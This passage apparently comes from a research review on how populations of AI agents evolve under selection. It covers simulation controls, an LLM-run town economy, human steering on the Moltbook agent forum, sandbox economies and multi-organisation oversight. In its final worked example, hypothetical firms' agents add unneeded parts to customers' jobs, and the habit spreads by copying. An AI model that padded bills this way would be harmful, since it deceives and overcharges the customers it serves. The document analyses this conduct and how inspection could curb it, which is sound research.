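A simulation needs runs without selection, like the neutral runs in the arithmetic market, and these should involve about as much copying as the runs with selection. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents per round in their neutral runs, which almost exactly matched the bankruptcy rate in the market that charged for tokens. In the market with fines, only 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt, so the neutral runs involved over two and a half times as much rewriting as that market. Rewriting seems, if anything, to raise accuracy, so this difference made it harder to show that fines raised it further.

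Repeated runs matter because the agents in one run are not independent. Pilgrim and colleagues collected 15,000 answers but treated each run as one observation, because agents in the same run inherit from one another. That left ten observations per market. Having few runs also limits what a study can detect. With six matched pairs of runs and a standard rank test, a difference can reach the usual 5% threshold only if all six pairs move in the same direction, and a moderate effect will often not be that consistent.

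Simulations need to be run on several models, because a result from one may not hold for others, as Vallinder and Hughes's donor game showed. They also need to be run with several versions of each prompt that a person would consider equivalent. It also helps to report any tuning, as Pilgrim and colleagues do in disclosing that they used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds.

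Researchers can measure mutation without running a market. They could take 1,000 constitutions that promise something to humans and 1,000 that don't, have the model revise each one once, and count how many in the first group lose the promise and how many in the second gain one. The counts could replace Chassang's assumption that both changes are equally likely. But rare gains are hard to measure. If none of the 1,000 constitutions gained a promise, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% or a hundred times lower, and the long-run outcome could differ greatly between the two. Pinter asked language models to estimate other quantities, but such estimates can't replace counts of these changes.

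### A town run by 100 agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a more detailed economy than any of the evolutionary models does. The researchers put 100 agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 items on their menus. The agents could work shifts, buy food, pay one another, talk and store memories. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Most runs used the language model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks. Money could enter or leave only through accounts for tourists and the government, so the researchers could trace every rupee.

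To study a rise in demand, they compared runs in which one tourist arrived every two hours, on average, with runs in which six arrived every hour:

| | Few tourists | Twelve times as many | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business, rupees | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages, rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
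| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Revenue more than quadrupled, but the small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance. The share of revenue spent on wages fell from 90% to 20%, and the owners kept the gains.

Twenty randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees directly and still held about 97% of it 13 days later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, although those estimates usually cover months.

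Regmi and colleagues also ran the town for longer with an ordinary number of tourists. The correlation between the agents' first and last rankings by wealth was 0.96 over two weeks, 0.83 over 12 weeks (four runs) and 0.75 over 26 weeks (one run). A two-week study would have made the agents' positions look almost fixed. None of the longer runs included a rise in tourism, so they don't show whether wages and prices would eventually have caught up.

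### The agents or the simulator?

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects the agents' behaviour. They used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. That may come from the model, but it may also come from the simulator, which gave every business a preset menu that stayed the same unless the owner changed it. Many real cafés would not change their prices within two weeks either. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but did not test this.

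About 97% of the agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly because the researchers had limited how many conversations an agent could join on the platform. Someone who saw only the failure rate might wrongly think the agents were bad at socialising. The agents did add to the failures by continuing to send invitations after thousands of identical error messages.

Replacing Qwen with another model, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome the researchers compared. Median wealth was 23% lower, and economic actions failed more than twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, and Regmi and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends on the choice of model rather than on memory. The evidence is uneven. The memory test had only six pairs of runs. The software that passed on gpt-oss-20b's commands also corrupted 16% to 35% of its actions until the researchers fixed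 it. Even a new map of the town, which should have made no difference, moved two of eight outcomes in the same direction in all six pairs.

The town has no selection, since no agent goes bankrupt and is replaced by copies of a richer one. It tests how a fixed population responds to events, as Pinter's model does, but not which agents would spread.

### Moltbook

Real populations of agents would be a better test, if researchers could tell whether agents or people were acting. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon had a claimed 1.5 million agents. Some appeared to declare themselves conscious, start a religion and turn against humanity. Security researchers then discovered that about 17,000 human accounts ran all these agents (Li 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent.

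Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that woke them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, to decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes the gaps between its posts less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average, and classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were classified as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced and 30% as unclear. None of the six phenomena that attracted the most attention began with a clearly autonomous account.

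This measure is rough. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time has a ratio of about 0.7, so it counts as unclear even though no human is involved. A single long interruption can distort the ratio even more. An agent that leaves exactly four hours between posts 29 times and 44 hours once has a ratio of about 1.3, so it looks human-influenced unless the analysis excludes the long gap.

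Moltbook closed for 44 hours, and Li treats the reopening as a test of the method because operators had to reconnect their agents. But the paper contradicts itself on the result, saying in one place that the human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the autonomous ones did. The timing categories also didn't match what the accounts wrote or who owned them. The evidence that people were heavily involved is strong, mainly because of the security flaw, but the 55% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many accounts they steered.

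Other studies had weaker checks. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the site did little or nothing to verify whether agents or people ran the accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify who ran them either, and had no human forum for comparison. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) treats every poster as an agent because each account had a verified link to an owner on Twitter, but that link doesn't show who wrote a post. Researchers also couldn't see the agents' system prompts, so when an agent advertised a cryptocurrency, they couldn't tell whether its principal had asked it to.

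Researchers could still measure who replied to whom and what they wrote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts collected over 40 days. Accounts returned only 3.3% of interactions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly found a well-connected network with little sustained conversation. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity. These records are useful for studying spam and leaked passwords, which do harm whoever posts them.

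They are much less useful for testing models of selection, because they don't include the agents' goals, their payoffs or their owners' reasons for keeping or dropping them. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classified as autonomous, 474 later stopped posting. Their owners may have preferred other agents, or just lost interest. Moltbook's rules also shaped behaviour, as the simulator's rules did in the town. For example, agents often wrote about "my human", but the site's instructions had suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today".

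### Trials in partly separated markets

A trial with real stakes and complete records would avoid many of these problems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless because nothing in it would matter to anyone outside, while a fully permeable one would just be part of the ordinary economy. Giving agents their own currency and limiting its exchange for ordinary money could keep the sandbox partly separate.

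Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials on limited tasks, such as managing a campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. Suppose each of 40 campus buildings has an agent that buys electricity with credits and can exchange at most $500 worth of credits for cash per day. If the agents' market crashed, the buildings could lose at most $20,000 in cash that day. A bad trade could still leave a laboratory freezer without power, because the limit applies only to money.

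Low stakes also make a trial less realistic. A building with $500 at risk has little reason to copy a ruthless neighbour, while a firm that might go bankrupt has a strong reason to. Researchers could raise the amount at risk in steps and watch for changes in behaviour. Project Deal was a small trial of roughly this kind, but nobody could replace an unsuccessful agent.

Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single participant controls permeability. If one building connects its agent to an outside energy market, price swings in that market can affect all 40 buildings. Keeping a trial partly separate therefore requires rules that every participant accepts and someone who can enforce them.

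### Where one organisation's control ends

Who could enforce such rules depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, addresses this question. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none can do this alone, and their incentives may conflict. The open internet has no central authority.

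As agents cross these boundaries, some failures fall outside any single organisation's control, and safety depends increasingly on shared agreements and public infrastructure. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, if anyone, but they do not recommend particular policies.

The same boundaries limit what anyone can measure. A firm that runs all the agents can read their prompts, record every copy and run a control without selection. On a shared platform, a firm would need other firms' consent to read their agents' prompts. On the open internet, researchers may not have a list of the agents.

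### A specification for one small market

The boiler firms share a website with common rules, so its operator could collect a good deal of the necessary information. This is a possible specification, with invented numbers:

| Input | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size of market | 20 firms with 20 jobs each per month | Known |
| Who deals with whom | Each customer gets three quotes | Known |
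| What customers see | Price, recommended work and reviews | Known |
| Agents' behaviour | Two firms' agents add an unneeded $100 part to a fifth of jobs | Measurable with test boilers |
| Gain from an unneeded part | $50 profit | Measurable from accounts |
| Loss if the customer finds out | $200 in refunds and lost business | Refunds measurable, lost business guessed |
| Chance that the customer finds out | 10% to 40% | Measurable, but slowly |
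| Random variation in a firm's monthly profit | Typically $400 | Measurable from accounts |
| Who copies whom | A tenth of firms each month look at a random rival and copy its agent if it earned more | Guessed |
| Accuracy of copying | Perfect | Measurable by repeated copying |
| Other human responses | None | Guessed |
| Length of a cycle | One month | Measurable from update records |
| Outcome for people | Money spent on unneeded parts | Measurable by inspection |

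Adding unneeded parts is profitable if customers find out less than a quarter of the time, because a $50 gain then outweighs a quarter of a $200 loss. With only 20 firms, chance also matters. If copying continues until all the firms behave alike, the results are:

| Chance that the customer finds out | Effect on a firm's monthly profit | Chance that every firm ends up adding parts |
|---|---|---|
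| 10% | +$120 | 49% |
| 25% | $0 | 10% |
| 40% | −$120 | 0.1% |

When customers find out 25% of the time, the habit doesn't affect profit, so this case is also a control without selection. The habit's chance of taking over then equals its starting share, two firms in twenty. When customers find out only 10% of the time, the habit is profitable but still dies out in about half of all runs, so we would learn very little from a single run.

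How fast the habit spreads depends on the guess about how often firms compare themselves with rivals. With a 10% chance of discovery, and enough firms for luck to average out, the habit would take about 11 years to spread from a tenth of firms to half. If every firm compared itself with a rival each month, the same spread would take about 13 months. Once all 20 firms had the habit, customers would spend $8,000 a month on unneeded parts, up from $800.

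The direction depends on how often customers find out, which is hard to measure while the habit is rare. If customers found out 20% of the time, an engineer would have to follow up about 400 jobs with unneeded parts to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 25%. The town has only eight such jobs a month, so this would take more than four years.

The town could also act without waiting for a precise answer. If customers discover a tenth of the unneeded parts by themselves, the town could inspect one job in six at random and tell the customer the result. That would raise the share discovered to a quarter, and the habit would no longer be profitable.
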